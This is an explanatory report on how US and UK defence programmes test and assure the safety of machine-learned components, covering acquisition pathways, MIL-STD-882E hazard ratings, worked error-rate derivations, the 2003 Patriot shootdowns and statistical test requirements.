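# Formal oversight and safety assurance of machine learning in defence acquisition

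## How defence buys and clears systems, and what machine learning changes

Armed forces buy most of their equipment from companies through acquisition programmes. Each programme has a named manager and covers buying, developing, testing and fielding a defence system. At set points, an official decides whether the programme may continue. The rules for those decisions developed around ships, aircraft and missiles, and later around software that programmers write line by line. Programmes now also buy machine-learned components, which are software whose behaviour developers have fitted to data instead of writing it as rules. Someone has to establish that these components are safe enough to use.

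Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system meets a stated claim. Oversight is review of a programme by people outside it who have defined powers to demand evidence or to stop it. A programme can have careful assurance that no outsider ever reviews, or reviewers with strong powers but very little assurance for them to review.

Most of the public record on how defence buys and clears systems is American or British. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) publishes its rules for buying and testing, and the UK Ministry of Defence publishes many of its own. Outsiders can usually learn what a test must contain but only sometimes the results, because much of the evidence is classified. Even the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the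 executive branch for Congress, leaves out certain programmes for that reason.

### An ordinary programme, step by step

Suppose the US Army wants a new cargo truck. It starts with a requirement, a statement of what the truck must do. For large purchases, a joint process across the services reviews that statement, and this process is new. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the Pentagon's buyers, lists the replacement of the previous process in January 2026.

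Three officials matter most in what follows. Under the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020), the basic rulebook for purchases, a programme manager plans and carries out the programme. A programme executive officer balances cost, schedule, risk and performance across a portfolio of programmes. The milestone decision authority sets the decision points and rules on each one; for some of the largest programmes, this is the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The manager proposes which of the department's own reporting requirements the programme will follow, and the decision authority approves the list. Nobody may waive a statutory requirement unless a law permits it. The Pentagon amended the rulebook again in April 2026, and the roles are shifting. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* (November 2025) gives "portfolio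 acquisition executives" the authority to quickly move money and adjust a system's features.

The requirement then becomes a specification, which goes into a contract. The specification might state that the truck, fully laden on a dry road, must stop from 60 km/h within 30 metres. Testers help write these documents because no one can later check a requirement that can't be measured.

Developmental testing follows, to find faults while the design can still change and to check the truck against its specification, which is called verification. The contractor runs some of these tests and government engineers run others. Testers load the truck, drive it at 60 km/h, brake and measure the stopping distance. If the truck needs 38 metres, it goes back to the designers.

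In operational testing, representative users try the system in representative conditions. Each service has its own operational test agency for this, separate from the programme manager. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) calls for the initial operational test to use production trucks or close equivalents, trained operators and realistic combat conditions. The contractor's staff may take part only as far as they would support the truck in real operations. So army drivers take the truck down a wet clay track at night, towing a trailer. If it stops in 29 metres on asphalt, as promised, but nobody can work the pedal in winter boots, it has passed verification and failed validation, the check that a system is fit for its intended use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the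 traditional Air Force pattern, in which a system that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing and the two phases do not overlap.

Two Pentagon offices are outside the programme. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) to judge weapons independently of the services. It picks programmes for its oversight list, monitors their tests and reports on them separately. GAO found that staff cuts since May 2025 have limited the breadth and depth of its oversight. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (the Pentagon AI office) promotes AI in the department and issues guidance on testing it.

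Certification is narrower than either kind of testing. An authorised body states in writing that a system meets a particular standard, such as one for airworthiness or for exchanging data with other systems. The programme manager works out which certificates the truck needs. If its radio shares data beyond the Army, the Joint Interoperability Test Command must certify it before it enters service, and again before an upgrade enters service.

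Some danger always remains. Suppose the brakes fade on very long descents and a fix would take another year. The programme manager, after consulting a representative of the users, decides which safety risks the programme must remove or reduce and which it can accept. A named official must then accept the remaining risk, called residual risk. Signing makes that official answerable for the risk, but it doesn't improve the brakes or provide evidence about them.

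Then the Army fields the truck. It declares initial operating capability when an ordinary unit can use the truck effectively, and full operating capability, sometimes years later, when the truck can do everything the Army bought it for. The National Academies committee treated full operating capability as the end of testing and development, but maintenance can lead to more testing. The Department of Defense provides for follow-on operational tests when somebody modifies a system, when its performance degrades, or when the mission, the surroundings or the enemy changes.

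All this is slow. GAO put the average time for a major programme to deliver a capability at over 12 years, and rising.

### The shorter routes

The truck took what the Pentagon calls the major capability pathway, one of six. Two of the others matter most for learned components.

The middle tier of acquisition largely bypasses the joint requirements process. It has a prototyping branch, in which the programme must field a working prototype within five years, and a fielding branch for proven technology, in which production starts within six months and fielding finishes within five years. The Department of Defense replaces the initial operational test with an "operational demonstration". This yields only a preliminary evaluation if the system will move to another pathway, but testers must plan it as though it were the full initial test if the system is going straight into service. As written,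 the rules therefore reduce paperwork and time more than they reduce the last test before service.

Practice may be looser than the rules. GAO found that 18 of 40 programmes that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. GAO was concerned about late delivery, but immaturity also matters for safety, because testing an unfinished prototype gives only weak evidence about the final product. Staff of the operational test office also told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the middle tier to avoid some operational testing. Their concern is about incentives and does not rest on a documented case.

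On the software pathway, small teams of users, testers, developers and security specialists release software in short cycles, using automated tools to build and test each version. Since March 2025 it has been the preferred pathway for all software components of weapon systems, so a learned component in a missile or aircraft may use it while the rest of the weapon takes the slow one. A lighter "operational assessment" can support an early release, but it can't replace the initial operational test that the Department of Defense requires to support the decision to deploy fully.

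The current leadership wants to move even faster. In its strategy, the Department of War calls for the acquisition system to "accept more risk", promises to remove reporting burdens from the middle tier, and plans to have fewer test managers and more testers.

### How developers make a learned component

Now give the truck a camera and a component that brakes when a person steps into the road. No programmer can write down what a person looks like as a pattern of pixel values. The developer instead collects images and pays people to mark the ones that contain a pedestrian. The component is a function $f_w$ that turns an image $x$ into an answer, such as the probability that somebody is in front of the truck. The letter $w$ stands for its adjustable numbers, often many millions of them. Training is a search for values that make the answers fit the marked examples:

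$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label for image $i$, and $L$ measures how wrong the component's answer is. The computer sets the numbers without anyone choosing their individual values. It starts from arbitrary values, measures the error over some of the examples, slightly adjusts every number in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. It rarely finds the true minimum, and in practice it doesn't need to.

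Developers divide their images before they start. Training data feeds the search. Validation data stays out of the search, and the developer uses it to compare versions and decide when to stop. Test data stays locked away until the end and supplies the score that counts. (The vocabulary is unlucky. A good score on validation data is not validation in the sense of fitness for use.)

A validation score can overstate a component's accuracy if the developer also used it to choose among versions. For example, if a developer compares twenty versions on the same 100 validation images, and each version has a true accuracy of 90% and makes errors independently of the others, there is about a 70% chance that the best one will score 95% or higher by luck alone. Testing the chosen version on fresh data removes this bias. An independent test set goes further, because the developer never has the data and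 so cannot tune the component to it, even by accident.

### Where the sequence strains

A reviewer can read the code of an ordinary brake controller and find the line that triggers the brakes. The pedestrian detector's code is short and mostly generic. Its learned numbers make it react to a child and ignore a signpost, and they contain no readable rules to inspect. Inspection catches many faults in conventional software before anyone runs a test. Without it, assurance has to depend more on testing.

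Testers also have less basis for predicting performance in conditions they have not tried. At constant deceleration, braking distance grows with the square of speed. If the truck stops in 30 metres from 60 km/h and in 53 metres from 80, an engineer can predict with some confidence that it needs about 41 metres from 70. No comparable law connects the detector's performance at noon with its performance at dusk in the rain. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's developmental test office, explains that small changes in the input can produce erratic changes in the output, and that no underlying theory lets testers interpolate between the points they have tried. The output of ordinary software can also jump unpredictably, but an engineer can usually trace the jump to a line of code.

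Verification faces a different problem, the lack of a complete specification. A requirement such as "stops within 30 metres" covers every necessary case, but "detects pedestrians" leaves open whether the system must detect a man carrying a mattress, a child behind a fence or a soldier in camouflage netting. The contract can set a target, such as detecting 99 of every 100 pedestrians in an agreed set of images, and a tester can verify that figure exactly. But the figure's value depends on the choice of images, and a detector could meet the target while missing every man carrying a mattress. The problem is worse for general-purpose models, such as large language models, because users can apply them to many tasks the developer never specified.

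The data therefore becomes part of the product. A wrong label or a missing season can put a fault into the component that can't be found by reading the code, which is why the Department of Defense wants testers to evaluate the data sets as well as the model. The National Academies committee called it a certainty that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. A mechanic can reason about how a truck driven only on gravel will behave on sand, but there is no comparable way to reason about how the detector will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

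The usual remedy for distribution shift is to retrain the component on newer data, but retraining undoes the approval. Replacing a brake pad doesn't change a vehicle's steering, whereas retraining can alter all of the component's parameters at once, so the new version may recognise people in snow but perform worse at night. The National Academies committee concluded that testers must check each new version under the old conditions as well as the new ones. To supply the newer data, vehicles must also record their sensor data in usable form and send it back, and the buyer has to include this in the requirement years earlier. Forward units often lack the bandwidth to send the data.

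A developer can freeze a model's parameters and identify that version exactly for as long as needed, so the Department of Defense goes too far when it describes fixed configurations for testing as a thing of the past. But a frozen model becomes outdated as conditions change, which creates constant pressure to update it. The Department plans more frequent follow-on tests for AI-enabled systems, and testers must review whether later software changes have invalidated data they had already accepted. However, follow-on testing generally doesn't apply to middle-tier programmes, so a learned component acquired through one can miss the tests meant for systems that keep changing.

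The National Academies committee wrote in 2023 that Air Force test processes were not designed for AI and "consequently fail". This was an informed judgement based on how models behave and on briefings by the service's test leaders, not on a count of accidents. The committee also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI. The few AI cases it knew of, such as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse imagery with machine learning, had been added to existing systems after fielding and outside the normal programme. The Pentagon has since added guidance, including a developmental testing guidebook for AI in February 2025, but its developmental test office still describes formal policy as unavailable.

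A formal oversight regime for learned components has seven parts. The first is a claim that the component is safe enough for certain uses under certain conditions, which together make up its operating envelope. The second is evidence bearing on that claim, and the third is a written argument explaining why the evidence is enough. The fourth is a review of the evidence and argument by people independent of the developer and the programme. The fifth is an official with the authority to refuse approval, and the sixth is access for the reviewers to the supplier's model and data. The seventh is a rule that approval lapses when the component, its data or its use changes, and must then be renewed.

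## What counts as safe performance

A claim that a component is safe enough means little unless it is clear what the claim covers. The US Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) defines a system as including personnel and data as well as the hardware and software "needed to perform a designated function within a stated environment". Operators are therefore part of the system, and a claim about the system holds only in the conditions stated in the claim. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an event that causes unintended death, injury or damage.

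A system performs safely if its risk of causing unintended harm stays within a stated limit when operators use it within its operating envelope. A safety claim has to name the harm, the limit and a unit of exposure, such as a mission or a flight hour. For a truck's brakes, the claim might be that trained drivers on paved roads will have fewer than one brake-related injury per million kilometres.

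In a hypothetical system, an image classifier on a drone proposes vehicles as targets, and a human operator accepts or rejects each one. Two units could use identical copies of the classifier and kill bystanders at very different rates if one unit's operators were alert and the other's were exhausted.

The classifier's supplier can fairly object that it can't promise anything about the whole system, because it doesn't choose the operators or plan the missions. The usual answer is to keep the safety claim at the level of the whole system, where the harm occurs, and derive from it a narrower requirement that the supplier can meet and the buyer can test.

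A classifier can be accurate, reliable and secure and still be unsafe. Suppose the invented classifier labels 999 of 1,000 vehicles correctly, and the one it gets wrong is an ambulance. An accuracy score gives that error no more weight than misjudging a tractor. The classifier may also be reliable, meaning that it never crashes and always gives the same answer to the same image, but then it will propose that ambulance as a target every time. It may be secure as well, but keeping attackers away from the training data doesn't help if a careless annotator labelled the ambulances as army lorries.

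Effectiveness is success at the military task. A unit could use the classifier to destroy every enemy vehicle in its sector and still hit two school buses. Lawfulness depends heavily on what a commander knew, intended and did to avoid harm. A commander who took every feasible precaution and made an honest mistake about a bus may have broken no law, but a safety engineer would still record the passengers' deaths as a mishap.

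### Hazard analysis under MIL-STD-882

The revision in force is MIL-STD-882E of May 2012, as amended by Change 1 of September 2023. The 2012 text told analysts to consider the public but did not define civilian harm. Change 1 defines it and adds civilian-harm requirements to the examples of what a programme must identify and pass down to its suppliers, according to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023). None of the amendments Hales lists changes the risk tables. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the U.S. Air Force would draft a wider revision, 882F, if the group recommended it and a senior council approved. The Air Force still cited Change 1 in safety rules of May 2026.

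Hazard analysis starts from possible harm and works back to its causes. Analysts examine the hardware, the software, the connections between them and the people who use them, and ask what could go wrong in each intended use. For the hypothetical classifier, their list might include a proposal to strike an ambulance, a video delay that draws the box around a neighbouring vehicle, and an operator who accepts proposals without looking. Each hazard goes into a tracking system with its causes, risk, chosen remedy, proof that the remedy works, and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk. The contractor and the government must both have access to the tracking system.

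The analysts then rate each hazard for severity and probability. Catastrophic means death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal means lost working days or at least $100,000, and Negligible is anything less. (Each category also has an environmental criterion.) The two ratings together give a risk level:

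| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth rating, Eliminated, applies only when the hazard is gone, and no amount of training or warning can justify it.

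Each probability rating has two verbal definitions, one for a single item and one for the whole fleet, and these can lead to different ratings for the same risk. Suppose the invented drone flies 500 missions in its life, with a one in 10,000 chance per mission of a fatal mistake. One drone then has about a 5% chance of ever making one, which fits the single-item description of Remote, "unlikely, but possible". A fleet of 200 drones should make about ten, which fits the fleet description of Occasional, "will occur several times". The risk is therefore Serious on the single-item reading but High on the fleet reading. Programmes must write down any numerical definitions they use, so a reviewer can at least see which reading they chose.

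The choice matters because the risk level determines who must accept the risk. MIL-STD-882E leaves the rank of that official to the department's acquisition instructions. Usually the programme manager accepts Medium and Low risks, the programme executive officer accepts Serious ones, and the service's acquisition executive, its most senior buying official, accepts High ones. A representative of the users, at the same level as the accepting official, must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. At the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, however, the U.S. Air Force lets the commander accept High risks without first consulting anyone outside the complex, and classes the standard's Serious risks as Medium.

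Programmes should also design hazards out where they can. Their next choices, in order, should be design changes that reduce the risk, engineered safeguards, warning devices, and finally procedures, training and protective equipment. The Department of Defense tells programmes to avoid relying on procedures, training and protective equipment alone for hazards that could kill or cause serious injury. An instruction to an operator to check every proposal is near the bottom of this list.

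### Where a component that only advises falls

Engineers can often estimate the failure rate of a pump or valve from the record of similar parts. The Department of Defense doesn't accept this method for software, because most software is specific to one application and has no comparable record. The amount of safety work instead depends on how severe a mishap could be and how much control the software has. The numbers below are criticality indices, where 1 means the most safety work is required.

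| Control category | Role of the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no chance of safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
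| Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding a mishap takes no operator action | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | None of these | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the safety functions in depth. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing. The department's definition of software includes computer data, so a network's learned parameters count as software.

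The supplier of the invented classifier would probably argue for Influential, which gives index 3, because nobody fires unless the operator acts, so no action is needed to avoid a mishap. But the department describes Influential software as producing "safety-related" information, a term it reserves for mishaps of Marginal or Negligible severity, and a strike on an ambulance is Catastrophic. Redundant fault tolerant, which gives index 2, looks like a better fit because it covers information for critical decisions. However, it also calls for several independent safeguards against each hazard, and an operator looking at the same image as the classifier is only one, of doubtful independence. Unless the system has another check, such as a second sensor or a map of protected sites, the nearest category is Semi-autonomous, which gives index 1. The fit isn't perfect, and another safety engineer could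 reasonably disagree. What the programme has to analyse therefore depends on how good a safeguard the operator is judged to be.

Even index 1 gives less assurance for a neural network than for ordinary software, because reading the code reveals little about what the network has learned. If a programme leaves index 1 tasks unspecified or incomplete, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The manager then either pays for the tasks or prepares the case for someone to accept a High risk. The same rule arguably applies to a programme that can't explain what "code analysis" would mean for ten million learned parameters.

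Newer guidance on autonomy doesn't settle the matter, because the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". The department also warns in the guidebook that systems acting without human control shift responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Much the same shift happens when an operator cannot check a decision aid's advice, even though the decision is formally still the operator's.

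### From a limit on harm to a limit on errors

Suppose the buyer of the invented classifier will tolerate, on average, one case per 10,000 missions in which somebody acts on a wrong proposal of a protected object, such as an ambulance. The camera sees 20 protected objects in an average mission, and the operator rejects 90% of wrong proposals. An analyst can draw this as a fault tree, a diagram that begins with the harm and traces the combinations of events that would produce it. Here a protected object must come into view, the classifier must propose it, and the operator must accept the proposal. Since all three have to happen, the analyst multiplies:

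$$N \times p \times (1-r) \le q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \le \frac{q}{N(1-r)} = \frac{1/10{,}000}{20 \times 0.1} = \frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

In this formula, $N$ is the number of protected objects per mission, $r$ is the share of wrong proposals that the operator rejects, $q$ is the tolerable number of wrongful actions per mission, and $p$ is the tolerable false-alarm rate. Here the classifier may wrongly propose at most 1 in 20,000 protected objects. If the operator rejects only 50% of wrong proposals, the limit tightens to 1 in 100,000, and with no operator check it is 1 in 200,000. It takes tens or hundreds of thousands of test trials to show that a rate is this low. The buyer also needs a separate target for finding real enemy vehicles, because a classifier that never proposes anything has no false alarms.

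The calculation assumes that each object gives the classifier one chance to be wrong. A video camera may record an ambulance in a hundred frames, and if one wrong frame is enough to trigger a proposal, the tolerable error rate per frame could be as low as 1 in 2 million. The calculation also assumes an average of 20 objects per mission, so a mission over a city with 200 carries ten times the risk. The false-alarm rate has to hold across the missions the unit flies, and any action on a proposal has to go through the operator. The 90% also has to apply to the mistakes this classifier makes.

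The assumption about the 90% is probably the weakest, because the average is wrong if the classifier and the operator tend to fail on the same objects. Correlation between the classifier's own errors on different objects does not affect the average.

Suppose trainers test the operator by planting wrong proposals at random among protected objects. 95% of the objects are easy, such as white ambulances in daylight, and the operator rejects 94% of the wrong proposals about them. The other 5% are ambulances seen through dust on a thermal camera, where the operator rejects only 20%. The overall score is about 90%. But if the classifier also handles the easy objects well, and all its false alarms are on the dusty ambulances, the operator will reject only 20% of those false alarms. The system then produces eight wrongful actions per 10,000 missions instead of the one expected from the overall score,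 even though the classifier still exactly meets its requirement of 1 in 20,000.

Errors can also be correlated between objects. If the classifier wrongly proposes one ambulance in a convoy as a target, it will probably propose the others too, and an operator who has accepted one is likely to accept the rest. An average of one wrongful action per 10,000 missions could therefore mean one strike on ten ambulances every 100,000 missions. A buyer who considers that worse than ten separate mistakes needs a second limit, on the number of people harmed in one event.

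The operator's performance may also depend on the classifier's. A long run of correct outputs encourages over-reliance on automation, the habit of accepting a machine's output without properly checking it. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 20,000, the classifier wrongly proposes a protected object once per 1,000 missions, so an operator who flies 200 missions a year would see this about every five years. A rejection rate measured with an early, error-prone version of the classifier may not hold once the supplier has improved the classifier enough to meet the requirement. Planted errors can keep operators in practice and give the buyer something to measure, provided the errors resemble the classifier's real ones.

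### A derivation for a taxiing aircraft

There are few published derivations of performance targets from a system's safety limit. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through one for an aircraft braking system that uses a neural network to detect "No Entry" signs during taxiing so that it can alert the pilots. Pai finds that research on pedestrian detection for cars often includes performance targets but little explanation of how they follow from safety objectives.

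Civil aviation engineers don't normally assign failure probabilities to software either. Pai justifies doing so for a network with fixed parameters because it is either right or wrong on each possible image $x$. Its failure rate is the total probability of the images it gets wrong:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the network's answer to $x$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. The rate therefore depends on both the network and its surroundings. Distribution shift can change the rate even when every parameter stays the same, so a safety claim without an operating envelope has no definite meaning.

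The derivation begins with severity. The pilots are supposed to watch for signs themselves and the alert is an extra layer, so an earlier safety assessment rated a malfunctioning alert as minor and allowed one per 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree divides that allowance among the parts of the system, and the learned component may miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The component examines 12 images in succession and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6. A missed sign therefore takes 7 or more missed images. If each image is an independent trial with miss probability $p$, then

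$$\Pr(\text{missed sign}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{i}(1-p)^{12-i}$$

This stays within the limit if $p$ is at most about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. A network that misses one image in ten would be good enough for a component that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

That generous allowance assumes that errors on different images are independent. With $p$ at 0.1, the formula gives about one missed sign in 20,000. But successive images from a moving aircraft are nearly identical, and mud that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in all 12. In the extreme case where all 12 images succeed or fail together, the component misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

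Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence serves only to set the requirements, and that testers must then check the component on realistic, correlated sequences. This works if they test the whole component against its limit of 2 in 10,000, but not if a buyer puts only the figure of 0.1 into the contract, because a network can meet that figure while the component misses far too many signs. Pai's requirements also cover only missed signs and leave false alarms for later work, which Pai concedes makes them too optimistic.

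The severity rating of minor depends on pilots looking for signs themselves. If they come to depend on the alert, a missed sign becomes more dangerous, and the limit at the start of the derivation is too loose.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot, a US Army air-defence missile system, ran on programmed rules in 2003 and had no machine-learned component, so it shows how a system can be unsafe through its boundaries and operators alone. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* reports that a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March, after the aircraft was mistaken for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Both crew members died. According to FlightGlobal, on 25 March an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it, and on 2 April a Patriot shot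 down an American fighter, killing the pilot.

The system was still effective. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to Fox News, the board called Patriot a "substantial success" in its summary and credited it with apparently shooting down nine ballistic missiles.

The official inquiries into the Tornado shootdown differed on what they counted as part of the system. US Central Command, which ran the war, concentrated on the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's officials attributed the misidentification to a failure of the Tornado's transponder, which answers radar signals to show that an aircraft is friendly. They concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures.

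The British Board of Inquiry looked more widely and found eight contributory factors, which are listed in the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003*. They include Patriot's criteria for classifying missiles, its rules of engagement, the crew's training, the battery's autonomous operation, and the routing of aircraft. Caplin (2004), the junior minister who reported the findings to Parliament, agreed that the transponder had failed but said that no single cause was to blame.

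If the system boundary includes only the software, Patriot arguably did what its designers intended, since the Tornado met classification criteria that Caplin described as wide. If it also includes the battery and its crew, the people involved followed their rules. The system is clearly unsafe only when the boundary also includes the aircraft, the transponder and the control of the airspace. The British inquiry is more useful for preventing a repeat, because several of the factors it identified would have remained even if every transponder had worked.

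The Patriot crew relied mainly on the machine's classification. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, so the battery was working alone. The Tornado's crew relied on a transponder that FlightGlobal says appeared to be working normally. The Board of Inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that this crew had about a minute to decide. It thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

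In the invented classifier's formula, the crew's rejection rate for this type of error was probably near zero, because they had so little to check the classification against. According to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, the Tornado was flying with a second aircraft whose transponder worked, and the crew would have been more likely to override the machine if they had known this.

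According to SpaceNews's account of its summary, the Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The Board also criticised the poor identification of friendly aircraft and the inability to combine data from different sensors. Giving troops a greater role would have achieved little without fixing those two faults, because operators would have been approving the same classifications with the same lack of information.

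A safety claim for Patriot that assumed working communications would not have covered this battery on the night it fired. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the board found the problem behind the shootings "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. Under MIL-STD-882E, when a programme knows of a hazard like this, the appropriate official must accept the remaining risk before the programme exposes anyone to it.

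## What testing can and cannot show

The invented drone classifier must propose no more than 1 in 20,000 protected objects, such as ambulances, as targets. That limit assumes that the operator rejects 90% of these wrong proposals, so testers have to check both figures.

The main American rules for such tests are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The operational test office wrote it for operational testing and for live fire testing, which examines whether a system survives attack and whether a weapon destroys its target. Its procedures focus on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and do not yet cover generative AI. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is only advice and deals with the earlier phase of testing, but it covers methods in much more detail.

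### Four sets of data and a guard

The Department of Defense uses an independent test set, reserved for testers, in addition to the usual training, validation and test data. Developers and testers share the ordinary test set so that they evaluate the model consistently. The independent set must not contain any examples from the other three.

The independent test set must represent real operations and include erroneous inputs, along with examples both like and unlike the training data. For the hypothetical classifier, the set could include ambulances from the regions where the developer collected images, ambulances from a country that paints them green, and frames with half the picture missing. Some examples may be synthetic.

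Someone has to keep this test set from the developer. The programme manager and the test organisations establish a "trusted agent" who helps build and maintain the test data. The operational test agency then works with the agent to choose the data and withhold it. The manual does not define a trusted agent or set rules for who may be one. The programme manager also wants the programme to pass on time, so this safeguard depends heavily on how firmly the test agency insists on its share of the decision.

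The wording is loose elsewhere too. One paragraph instructs testers to withhold "the test datasets". This presumably means the independent set, because an earlier paragraph has them share the test set with developers. A third paragraph specifies only data "not used for training", which could include data a developer has spent months using to tune the model.

In the guidebook, the Department of Defense describes a common practice of setting aside 10 to 30% of the collected data for testing and perhaps drawing the independent test set from that share. Testers should verify that the portions are statistically similar. This takes little extra work, but the independent set will have the same gaps as the developer's own collection. If the developer collected no images of ambulances in snow, the test set won't have any either. Testers need data from separate collections to find out how the model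 performs in places where the developer collected none.

The test plan must also include data cards and model cards. A data card records where the data came from, how the developer processed it and what its known limits are. A model card describes the model's intended uses, its shortcomings and how it scored under various conditions. Developers usually write both, so testers should use them to decide what to test, not as independent evidence. For example, if the data card for the invented classifier shows that every image dates from July, testers know to test it on images with snow. The Department of Defense considers a detailed model card a good sign about the contractor, which seems fair, though a contractor can also write a detailed card for a poor model.

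The department requires formal verification and validation of the data as well, but by February 2025 it had issued no official guidance on how to comply.

### Operators, attackers and coverage

A model that passes its tests on a workstation can fail on a drone. Engineers often compress a model to fit smaller hardware, for example, and compression can change its outputs. The Department of Defense therefore requires the model to be tested inside the complete system, with its users. Testers must find out whether users can predict what the system will do, recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm.

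These are the tests that could check the invented classifier's 90% rejection rate, but a good classifier makes few mistakes for operators to catch. Testers need about 140 wrong proposals to estimate a rejection rate near 90% to within five percentage points. If the classifier makes 1 error per 20,000 protected objects, they would have to show it nearly 3 million to collect that many. In practice they will plant errors, and could reasonably use mistakes this classifier has made under deliberate attack.

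Live fire testing must include such attacks. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data that the developer uses for training or testing. In evasion, the attacker changes what the camera sees, perhaps by painting a pattern on a lorry's roof. Interrogation means querying a system to learn about it. The manual also lists extraction, but its glossary defines the term as retrieving information from data with AI, which is not an attack. Security researchers normally use the term for stealing a model or its training data.

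Searching for the worst case is useful even when no enemy is involved. Ordinary test plans spread trials over a grid of conditions and interpolate between them. The Department of Defense warns in the guidebook that this tends to make a learned component look more predictable than it is. Average and worst-case performance typically need separate tests. To test the worst case, a program can alter an image slightly, keep the changes that make the classifier less certain, and repeat until the classifier makes an error.

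A search for images that the classifier fails on can prove that a fault exists, but it can't show how often the fault will matter. Testers also have to keep these images out of the random sample they use to estimate the failure rate, since they didn't choose them at random.

The Department of Defense leaves test agencies to define how much testing is adequate. Its manual suggests measuring how much the test data differs from the training data, and how well the combinations of features in the test data match those in real operations, but it sets no threshold for either. The manual also names combinatorial testing, which lets testers count the combinations they have covered. Suppose testers describe each scene for the invented classifier by five conditions, such as weather and time of day, with four possible values each. That gives 1,024 possible scenes but only 160 pairs of values, such as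 fog at dusk. Each scene contains ten pairs, and 16 well-chosen scenes can cover all 160.

Testing these 16 scenes is an efficient way to find faults that appear when two conditions coincide, but the scenes contain only a quarter of the possible three-way combinations. No coverage measure can include a condition that nobody thought to list.

### Counting error-free trials

Coverage shows where testers have looked, but the limit of 1 in 20,000 also demands a large number of trials. Suppose each trial independently has a chance $p$ of an error. The chance of $n$ trials without any error is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

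$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, or 2.996, rounded. To support an error rate of at most 1 in 20,000, the hypothetical classifier needs about 59,900 error-free trials. If the operator catches only half of the wrong proposals, the maximum error rate drops to 1 in 100,000, which requires about 299,600 error-free trials.

If a classifier's error rate were at or above the limit, it would have at most a 5% chance of completing the test without an error. This does not mean that a classifier that passes has a 95% probability of being good enough. A good classifier can also easily fail. One with a true error rate of 1 in 40,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 59,900 trials without an error. To have a 90% chance of passing, a classifier would need an error rate about 28 times lower than the limit.

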